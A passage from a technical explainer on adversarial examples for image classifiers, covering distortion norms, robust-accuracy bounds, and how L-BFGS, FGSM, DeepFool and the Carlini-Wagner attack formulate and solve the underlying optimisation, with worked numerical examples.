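# Adversarial examples as constrained optimisation: how attacks are formulated, compared, and reused in data cloaking and poisoning

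## What is an adversarial example, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Typically, the input is a photograph, and a change too faint to see makes an image classifier assign it to the wrong class. The attacker computes this change from the model by optimisation, rather than adding random noise.

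Two groups independently published the first demonstrations on neural networks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published 2013) came to the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Earlier researchers had evaded only linear classifiers and some close relatives, but this group used gradient descent to also evade support vector machines (a standard type of classifier before deep learning) and small neural networks. In a toy demonstration, they altered a handwritten "3" until a model classified it as a "7". In a more realistic one, they added keywords to malicious PDF files, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get a file past a linear detector.

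Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered photographs of various things until AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. More than a decade later, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write that a great many trained networks still have adversarial examples, in sound as well as in images, and that proposed defences usually hold against known attacks and then weaken under better ones.

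### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image or three for each pixel of a colour image, all between 0 and 1. For MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, $n$ is 784. The last layer but one produces a raw score for each of the $m$ classes. These scores are the logits, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write them $Z(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

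$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People usually read $F(x)_i$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest $F(x)_i$, which also has the largest logit.

Take a classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original picture | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
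| Probabilities, original picture | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Logits, altered picture | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Probabilities, altered picture | 0.401 | 0.490 | 0.109 |

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. For an image whose true class is $y$, it equals $-\ln F(x)_y$, so it is near 0 when the classifier gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Altering the cat image raises the loss from 0.417 to 0.914 and changes the label to "dog".

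A high cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong label. If the three probabilities had been 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the loss would have been 0.916, slightly higher than for the altered picture, but the label would still have been "cat". Whether the label is correct depends on the gap between the true class's logit and the largest of the others.

An attacker can change the loss efficiently by using its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, to find which pixels matter and in which direction to change them. The gradient is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each input value, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The model's weights stay fixed in this calculation, whereas training holds the images fixed and differentiates with respect to the weights.

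Biggio and colleagues worked these gradients out for several kinds of classifier. A linear score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ has gradient $w$, the same at every image. For a network with one hidden layer, sigmoid units $h_k$ and a sigmoid output $g$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\, h_k(1-h_k)\, v_{ki}$$

where $v_{ki}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$ and $w_k$ the weight from that unit to the output. The factor $g(1-g)$ matters for what follows. When the output is 0.999, the factor is about 0.001, and the gradient nearly vanishes even if a large enough change to the image would still flip the label.

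A linear model shows why small changes to many pixels can have a large effect. Suppose a score has 784 weights, one per pixel, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Moving every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the steps have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.14. Real networks are not linear, but chosen changes also affect them far more than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on MNIST digits to 0% with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

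Random testing is therefore a poor way of finding such inputs. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds when the altered image $x'$ receives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when $x'$ receives the wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. The altered cat above is a success for an untargeted attack and for one aimed at "dog", but not for one aimed at "fox".

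The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author wants malicious files to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse.

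A white-box attack may use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack may use less, perhaps only the labels that the model returns. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box access as the standard for testing, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse does not hold. In the 2013 PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues also withheld the detector from the attacker and trained a surrogate model on only 100 files, using labels from the real detector. The attack succeeded only slightly less often than it did with full access.

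### Norms, valid pixels and perception

Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. Its size is the distortion, and most papers measure it with a $p$-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives L1 and L2, and letting $p$ grow without limit gives L∞. L0 does not come from the formula; it is a simple count. For a picture with four pixels and the change $\delta = (0.1, -0.2, 0, 0.2)$ the values are:

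| Norm | What it measures | Value for $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.2 |

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm, so a distortion figure means little unless the norm is given. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Shifting all 784 pixels by 8/255, a barely visible amount, has an L0 of 784, an L1 of 24.6, an L2 of 0.88 and an L∞ of 0.031. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller under L0 and L1 but larger under L2 and L∞.

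Distances reported in different papers can also be hard to compare because their units differ. Szegedy and colleagues divided the squared L2 distance by the number of pixels before taking the root, so the 0.058 they report for one MNIST network corresponds to an ordinary L2 distance of about 1.6. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once in L0 even if all three of its colour values change.

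An altered image must also be valid, which means every entry of $x + \delta$ has to stay between 0 and 1. This is called the box constraint. If a pixel is 0.95 and an attack adds 0.2, the result of 1.15 is not a valid brightness, and clipping it to 1 leaves a change of only 0.05. Other kinds of data have similar constraints. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues let keyword counts increase but not decrease.

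No $p$-norm matches human vision well. Blurring a photograph is obvious to the eye but produces a small L2 change, because L2 treats each pixel separately. Work on protecting photographs and artwork often uses two perceptual distances, DSSIM and LPIPS. DSSIM measures how far two images differ in local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 0 when they are identical. LPIPS runs both images through a trained neural network and adds up the differences between the network's internal features for each image, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity.

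*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that alters people's own photographs to mislead face recognition. It keeps the change below a DSSIM of 0.007, a level the paper describes as imperceptible. The evidence that such measures track human perception is mixed. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, which introduced LPIPS, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people an image patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. L2 agreed with the answers 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, the similarity index behind DSSIM, agreed 63.1% of the time. Features from three image-recognition networks scored 67% to 69% before being fitted to human judgements, and people scored 73.9% when compared with one another. SSIM was not designed for shifts and warps, which the test included, so the result may understate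 its value for faint pixel changes.

Despite all this, research on attacks has mostly kept to $p$-norms, because they are exact and easy to compute. Carlini and colleagues defend this choice by arguing, it seems rightly, that a model that fails against small $p$-norm changes will almost certainly fail in realistic conditions too, even though resisting such changes does not make a model safe in those conditions.

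### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

With a distance and a limit $\varepsilon$ in hand, one can define how robust a classifier is. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each by up to $\varepsilon$. In the notation of Brau and colleagues, with $f$ for the classifier and $d$ for the distance,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}\big\{\, f(X) = Y \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = f(X) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(X,x') \le \varepsilon \,\big\}$$

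At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. For larger $\varepsilon$, the definition covers every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$, and even a small image has far too many to check one by one. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack may minimise the distortion, maximise the loss within $\varepsilon$, or optimise a weighted sum of the two. In each case, finding an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ proves that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one does not prove that it is.

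A successful attack proves that the true minimum distortion for that input is no larger than the one found, since anyone can check the altered image by feeding it to the model. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that if an attack succeeds on a fraction $E$ of a test set, at most $1 - E$ of the inputs can be robust. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 40 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. If a better attack flips 75, the upper bound drops to 15%, even though the model hasn't changed. Papers often report the accuracy that remains after an attack as "robust accuracy", but it is safest to read this figure as an upper bound.

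In the 2013 PDF study, neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines because, for most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without evading the detector. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output was almost flat and the factor $g(1-g)$ nearly vanished, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack evaded the same networks far more often.

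A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the predicted label, so the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so practical methods use looser proofs. In MNIST experiments in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which an attack had found adversarial examples, except on networks trained to be certifiable.

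*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested how close an attack comes to the true minimum distortion, which can be found on a very small network. The network was an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. The researchers ran a strong attack on 10 images with each of the 9 wrong digits as target, then used an exact solver to search for anything closer. Under L∞, the solver finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases the attack's average distortion was 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038, so the attack was close to optimal on average, at least on so small a network. In many single cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Random starting steps did not help much. A small first step towards the true minimum did help, but an attacker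 would need to know already where that minimum was.

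## How does the search for an adversarial example become a constrained optimisation problem?

An attacker wants to make a small change to an image that causes the model to mislabel it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes this search as minimising two objectives, the distortion and a loss that is low when the model's label is wrong, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. No image is best on both objectives, because the original has zero distortion but the right label, and the image with the lowest loss may look nothing like the original. An attack therefore has to turn the two objectives into a problem with one answer.

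### Three forms of the problem

A minimum-norm attack insists on a wrong label and minimises the distortion:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

For a targeted attack, the first condition becomes $C(x+\delta)=t$.

A fixed-budget attack sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the distortion and looks for the worst loss within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

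Here $\ell$ is a loss for the true class, such as cross-entropy. The attack can keep increasing this loss after the input crosses the decision boundary. The version in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a security-focused history of the field, compares the true class's score with that of the highest-scoring other class and uses the full allowed distance to make the error as confident as possible.

The penalty form replaces the condition on the label with a price:

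$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The function $f$ decreases as the model gets closer to predicting the label the attacker wants, and the weight $c>0$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept to reduce $f$.

### Minimum distortions give the whole robustness curve

Let $\delta^\star(x)$ be the smallest change that makes the model misclassify $x$. The model classifies $x$ correctly under every change of size up to $\varepsilon$ exactly when $\|\delta^\star(x)\|_p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy on a test set $\mathcal{D}$ is therefore a simple count, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write as

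$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{I}\big[\,\|\delta^\star(x)\|_p>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose five images have minimum distortions of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The model already gets the first one wrong, which is why its distance is 0.

| Limit ε | Images with a larger minimum distortion | Robust accuracy |
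|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

Five numbers determine the curve at every $\varepsilon$. A perfect fixed-budget attack at $\varepsilon=0.2$ would give only one point on it, 60%, and an evaluator would have to rerun the attack at other values of $\varepsilon$ to find the rest.

Comparing the robustness of two models at a single $\varepsilon$ can mislead, because their curves can cross, and the ranking then depends on the $\varepsilon$ chosen. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots an example with two linear classifiers. One averages many inputs and is very accurate, but it loses its accuracy under small L∞ changes. The other relies on a single input and is less accurate, but it keeps its accuracy for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

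Since a real attack gives only an upper bound on each distance, its curve lies on or above the true one.

### The L-BFGS attack

The minimum-norm problem is hard to solve, mainly because $C$ returns a label. Changing a pixel slightly almost always leaves the label unchanged, so the derivative of $C$ is zero nearly everywhere, and it does not exist at the decision boundary. A gradient method therefore has no direction to follow. The set of images that a deep network labels $t$ can also have almost any shape, so a search may reach one part of it while another part is closer to the original image.

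Szegedy and colleagues got round the first difficulty in 2013 by replacing the label condition with the classifier's loss for the target class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Unlike the label, the loss changes smoothly and has a useful gradient. For a given $c$, they minimised this sum with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. To enforce the box constraint, they used a version that keeps each variable within set limits. They then checked the label, changed $c$ and solved again, using a line search to find the value of $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example.

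The role of $c$ is easy to get backwards because it depends on which term $c$ multiplies. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the smallest $c$ that gives the target label, but in their formula $c$ multiplies the distance. A small $c$ therefore penalises large changes only lightly and makes success easy, so the closest image should come from the largest $c$ that still works. Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss by $c$, as in the penalty form above, so the smallest successful $c$ is the one to look for.

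Solving the problem again for each $c$ is slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that, on a 2015 laptop, the attack on one network took more than 50 seconds for a single image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### A classifier with two pixels

For a linear classifier, all three forms can be solved by hand. Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and the score

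$$g(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2.5$$

The classifier gives the correct label when $g$ is positive. Here $g=1$, which is the margin the attack has to remove. If a tie counts as a success, the attack needs $3\delta_1+4\delta_2\le-1$.

Under L∞, both pixels may move by up to $\varepsilon$. Lowering both by the full amount reduces the score by $3\varepsilon+4\varepsilon=7\varepsilon$, so the minimum distortion is 1/7. Under L1, the sizes of the two changes may add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Each unit of change lowers the score by 3 at the first pixel and by 4 at the second, so the best attack changes only the second pixel and needs a distortion of 1/4. Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the drop in score to the length of the change times the length of the weight vector, which is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The minimum distortion is therefore 1/5, and reaching it requires a change in the direction opposite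 to the weight vector.

| Norm of the change | Largest drop in score per unit | Minimum distortion | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 (L2 norm of the weights) | 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | 7 (L1 norm of the weights) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−1/7, −1/7) |
| L1 | 4 (L∞ norm of the weights) | 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |

The middle column contains what mathematicians call the dual norm of the weights, the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ of size 1. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives it for every $p$-norm with $p\ge1$:

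$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Overcoming a margin $m$ therefore requires a distortion of at least $m/\|w\|_q$, and a suitably chosen change achieves this minimum. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 and L∞ norms are dual to each other.

The choice of norm matters much more when an image has many pixels. For the earlier linear score with 784 weights of ±0.1, removing a margin of 3.92 requires a distortion of at least 0.05 in L∞, 1.4 in L2 and 39.2 in L1.

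Now the penalty form, using squared L2 distance and a hinge penalty, which charges for whatever margin is left and nothing once it is gone:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(0,\ 1+3\delta_1+4\delta_2\big)$$

Sideways movement adds distance without lowering the score, so the best change points directly against the weights, with some length $s$. The objective is then $s^2+c\max(0,\,1-5s)$. While some margin remains, its derivative is $2s-5c$, which is zero at $s=2.5c$. With $c=0.04$, the change has length 0.1 and removes only half the margin, so the attack fails. The length reaches the required 0.2 at $c=0.08$, where the attack first succeeds. For larger $c$, the length stays at 0.2, because the penalty is already zero and going further would only add distance.

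The value 0.08 is specific to this classifier. Multiplying the weights and the offset by 10 doesn't change any label or minimum distortion, but the attack then starts to succeed at $c=0.008$.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the L∞ solution to whole networks. They approximated the loss near the image by a linear function:

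$$\ell(x+\delta,y)\approx\ell(x,y)+\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$. As in the two-pixel example, the best use of an L∞ allowance is to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, followed by clipping to valid pixel values.

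For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM solves the fixed-budget problem exactly, apart from any clipping. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the cross-entropy is about −0.27 × (3, 4), or (−0.81, −1.08). The factor 0.27 depends on how confident the classifier is, but taking the sign removes it and leaves (−1, −1). The margin falls to 0.3 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the label stays the same, and to −0.05 at $\varepsilon=0.15$, where the label changes. It reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1/7$, the minimum distortion found above.

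Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon=0.25$. The same $\varepsilon$ made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, although they note that people can still read such digits easily. In one example, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave to a photograph.

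They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Later measurements complicate this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The networks were also less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which the paper treats as a refutation. But Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, since the logit can change almost linearly along a line that crosses many pieces. The linear approximation seems accurate enough to suggest a direction but not to locate the boundary exactly. Taking several smaller steps and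 recomputing the gradient each time works better than taking one large step.

### DeepFool

DeepFool also treats the network as linear, but it solves the minimum-norm problem and corrects its estimate as it goes. For two classes, it replaces the score at the current image $x_i$ by its tangent plane and jumps to the nearest point where that plane is zero:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_i)$$

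For the two-pixel classifier, one step gives (−0.12, −0.16), the exact answer. For a curved score, the algorithm repeats the step until the label changes. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel and equals $1-6s+5s^2$ after a change of $s$, so the boundary is at 0.2. Successive steps bring $s$ to 0.167, 0.199 and 0.200, but never quite cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final change by 1.02 so that the input crosses it.

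Curvature in the other direction makes the first step overshoot the boundary. If the score is $1-4s-5s^2$, the boundary is again at 0.2, but the first step lands at 0.25. The label has changed, so the algorithm stops with a distortion 25% above the minimum. DeepFool is a greedy method and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, as the DeepFool paper acknowledges.

With more than two classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between its logit and the original class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest rival, which is not always the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a rival with a logit gap of 1 and a gradient difference of length 5 is 0.2 away, while one with a gap of 0.5 and a gradient difference of length 2 is 0.25 away. If the classifier is linear, the algorithm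 finds the exact minimum distance, because the region with the original label is a polyhedron and the algorithm finds its closest face.

The dual-norm rule extends DeepFool to other norms. Under L∞, each step changes every pixel by the same amount, and a sign vector determines whether each pixel goes up or down. This is much like FGSM, except that DeepFool calculates the step size from the gap and the gradient.

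On an MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the L2 length of each attack's change as a percentage of the image's L2 length. The average was 20% for DeepFool, 25% for the L-BFGS attack and 100% for FGSM. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, FGSM 20 milliseconds and L-BFGS more than 4 seconds. The length comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is designed for L∞ and used a single $\varepsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison between DeepFool and L-BFGS is more informative, since both minimise L2 distance.

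### Are the penalty and constrained forms equivalent?

Carlini and Wagner write that the two forms are equivalent, in the sense that for some $c>0$ the best solution of the penalty form is also the best for the constrained problem. Whether this is true depends on $f$ and the shape of the problem.

The hinge penalty in the two-pixel example passes the test for every $c$ from 0.08 upwards. *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) proves the general result for convex problems. If the constrained problem has a solution, and some point satisfies all the constraints, with the non-linear ones satisfied strictly, then any hinge weight above a finite threshold gives exactly the constrained solutions. The threshold is the largest Lagrange multiplier, where a multiplier is the rate at which the optimal objective value rises as a constraint tightens. In the example, removing a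 margin $m$ requires a squared distance of $m^2/25$. The derivative at $m=1$ is 2/25, which equals the threshold of 0.08.

This works because the hinge has a kink at the boundary, sloping at a fixed rate before it and staying flat beyond it. Squaring the hinge removes the kink, and the best length becomes $5c/(1+25c)$. This length is 0.192 at $c=1$ and approaches 0.2 as $c$ grows, but does not reach 0.2 for any finite $c$.

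Cross-entropy has the opposite problem, because it keeps decreasing as the error becomes more confident after the label has changed. If cross-entropy towards the wrong class replaces the hinge, the two-pixel attack reaches the boundary at $c=0.16$, but at $c=1$ the change has length 0.485, more than twice the minimum. Only one value of $c$ is equivalent, instead of a range.

With three classes, there may be no such value even for a linear classifier. Suppose the cat logit is fixed at 1, the dog logit is 5 times the change in one pixel, and the fox logit is 5 times the change in another. The closest image labelled "dog" changes only the first pixel, by 0.2. Cross-entropy also falls when the fox becomes less likely, so the penalty form always darkens the second pixel too. With squared L2 distance, the closest image it finds that is labelled "dog" is 0.205 away. Szegedy and colleagues wrote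 that their method would be exact for convex losses, and this loss is convex. But the method then finds the smallest change that lowers the loss to a certain level, which is not quite the same as the smallest change that gives the target label.

A weighted sum can fail more badly when the problem is non-convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which is about training models rather than attacking them, gives the simple case of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the answer is $x\approx0.64$, where the cosine is 0.8. The weighted sum $\cos x+c\sin x$ is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. For $c<1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the constraint, and for $c>1$ it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives a cosine of 1, so no $c$ gives the right answer. In an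 attack with a cross-entropy term, the same failure would make the line search jump from a failed image to one well past the boundary, skipping the closest adversarial example.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that charge only for violations, and their example shows why. If the hinge $c\max(0,\sin x-0.6)$ replaces $c\sin x$, then at $\pi/2$ the cosine is 0 and the penalty is $0.4c$. For any $c$ above 2, the objective at that point exceeds 0.8, its value at the correct answer, so minimising it gives the correct answer. A finite weight is therefore enough, although the convex threshold, the Lagrange multiplier of 0.75, is too low.

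The same reasoning largely supports Carlini and Wagner's claim for a hinge on the logits. The claim would be most likely to fail if the gap between logits flattened out as it approached zero, as the squared hinge does. Their small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 consist of linear layers, pooling and piecewise-linear units, so the gap is also piecewise linear and reaches zero at a nonzero slope. Some finite $c$ therefore makes the two forms agree, provided that an adversarial example exists. For more general functions, *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions, again under regularity assumptions.

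This analysis applies to the best possible solution, which gradient descent on a deep network may not find. With a hinge on the logits, raising $c$ past the threshold should not make the solution worse. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiment, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but the images it found were further from the originals, because the first steps of gradient descent reduced the penalty as fast as possible and largely ignored the distance.

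## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack solve the problem?

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack that solves the penalty form by gradient descent. It has separate versions for L2, L0 and L∞. Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses, three ways of keeping pixels valid and a wide range of values for $c$ to find the combination that gave the closest adversarial examples, which became the L2 attack. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and the L∞ attack keeps the L2 attack's loss but replaces the distance term.

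### Seven candidate losses

For a targeted attack, the loss $f$ should be positive until the model gives the target label $t$, and zero or negative from then on. Many functions do this at least roughly. Write $P$ for the gap between the largest probability among the other classes and the target's probability, and $G$ for the same gap between logits:

$$P=\max_{i\neq t}F(x')_i-F(x')_t,\qquad G=\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t$$

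For the altered cat picture with "fox" as the target, $P$ is 0.490 − 0.109 = 0.381 and $G$ is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. Both gaps reach zero when "fox" and "dog" have equal scores.

Carlini and Wagner tested each loss on 1,000 random cases from MNIST. The figures below are for randomly chosen target classes, and the tanh substitution explained later keeps the pixels valid. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$.

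| Loss | Formula | Mean L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy (discussed below) | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | $\max(0,P)$ | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(P)-\ln 2$ | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | $\max(0,\ 0.5-F(x')_t)$ | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | $-\ln(2F(x')_t)$, corrected | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | $\max(0,G)$ | 3.47 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(G)-\ln 2$ | 3.53 | 100% |

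The margin loss $f_6$ performed best. The mean for $f_2$ is lower, but it covers only the 44% of cases in which the attack succeeded, presumably the easier ones. With the hardest target for each image, $f_2$ succeeded in 18% of cases and $f_6$ in all of them. The ranking on CIFAR-10 was the same.

Two of the paper's formulas need correcting. Carlini and Wagner print $f_5$ as $-\log(2F(x')_t-2)$, but a probability is at most 1, so this takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number. The version in the table is zero when the target's probability is one half, which seems to be what they intended. They also print $f_1$ as 1 minus the cross-entropy for the target class, but minimising that would make the target less likely.

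Even in corrected form, $f_4$ and $f_5$ are slightly too strict, because a class can have the highest probability even when that probability is below one half. In the altered cat picture, "dog" is the top class with 0.490, so $f_4$ is still 0.01 although the attack has already succeeded.

### Why the logit margin works best

The target class's logit rises almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example. Softmax turns this rise into an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply, so a loss built on the raw probability is also nearly flat around the original image.

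The slopes of the losses are easy to calculate with two classes. For that case, the table shows how fast three of the losses fall as the true class's lead over the target shrinks.

| Lead of the true class, in logits | Target's probability | Slope of $f_4$ | Slope of $f_5$ | Slope of $f_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.731 | 1 |
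| Just above 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |

Gradient descent starts at the original image, where the distance is zero, so any movement increases the distance term. If that term is a plain norm, it grows by 1 for each unit of movement, and the attack leaves the original image only if $c$ times the slope of the loss exceeds 1. With $f_4$ and a lead of 14, this requires a $c$ of about a million. At the decision boundary, the slope is about 300,000 times larger, and the same $c$ makes the loss term far outweigh the distance term, so no single $c$ works at both ends of the path. The slope of $f_6$ is constant along the path, so one $c$ can balance the two terms throughout.

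Carlini and Wagner's measurements agree with this account. When they let $c$ range from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average value for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

Carlini and Wagner explain the poor result of $f_1$ in the same way. Its average gradient was $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. But cross-entropy towards the target class is steepest at the start. Apart from a constant, it equals the corrected $f_5$, which came within about 3% of $f_6$. The measured gradients instead fit $\ln(1-F(x')_t)$, whose slope is the target's probability.

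In an August 2016 draft of the paper, the attack was untargeted and $f_1$ lowered the log-probability of the correct class, which may explain the mix-up. With two classes, that log-probability is exactly $\ln(1-F(x')_t)$. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst-performing loss, but their figures are probably evidence against only the form in $f_1$, as cross-entropy towards a target did well.

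The logit margin also has the advantage that it stops falling once the label has changed, but this had little effect on the results. The losses that keep falling after success, $f_5$ and $f_7$, gave distortions only 2% to 3% larger. Most of the logit margin's benefit seems to come from having a useful gradient at the start.

The attack relies on logits, so Carlini (2016) asks users of *nn robust attacks*, the code published with the paper, to supply a model without its softmax layer.

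### Keeping every pixel valid

Szegedy and colleagues used the L-BFGS algorithm, which can enforce the box constraint by itself. Ordinary gradient descent cannot, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding the constraint.

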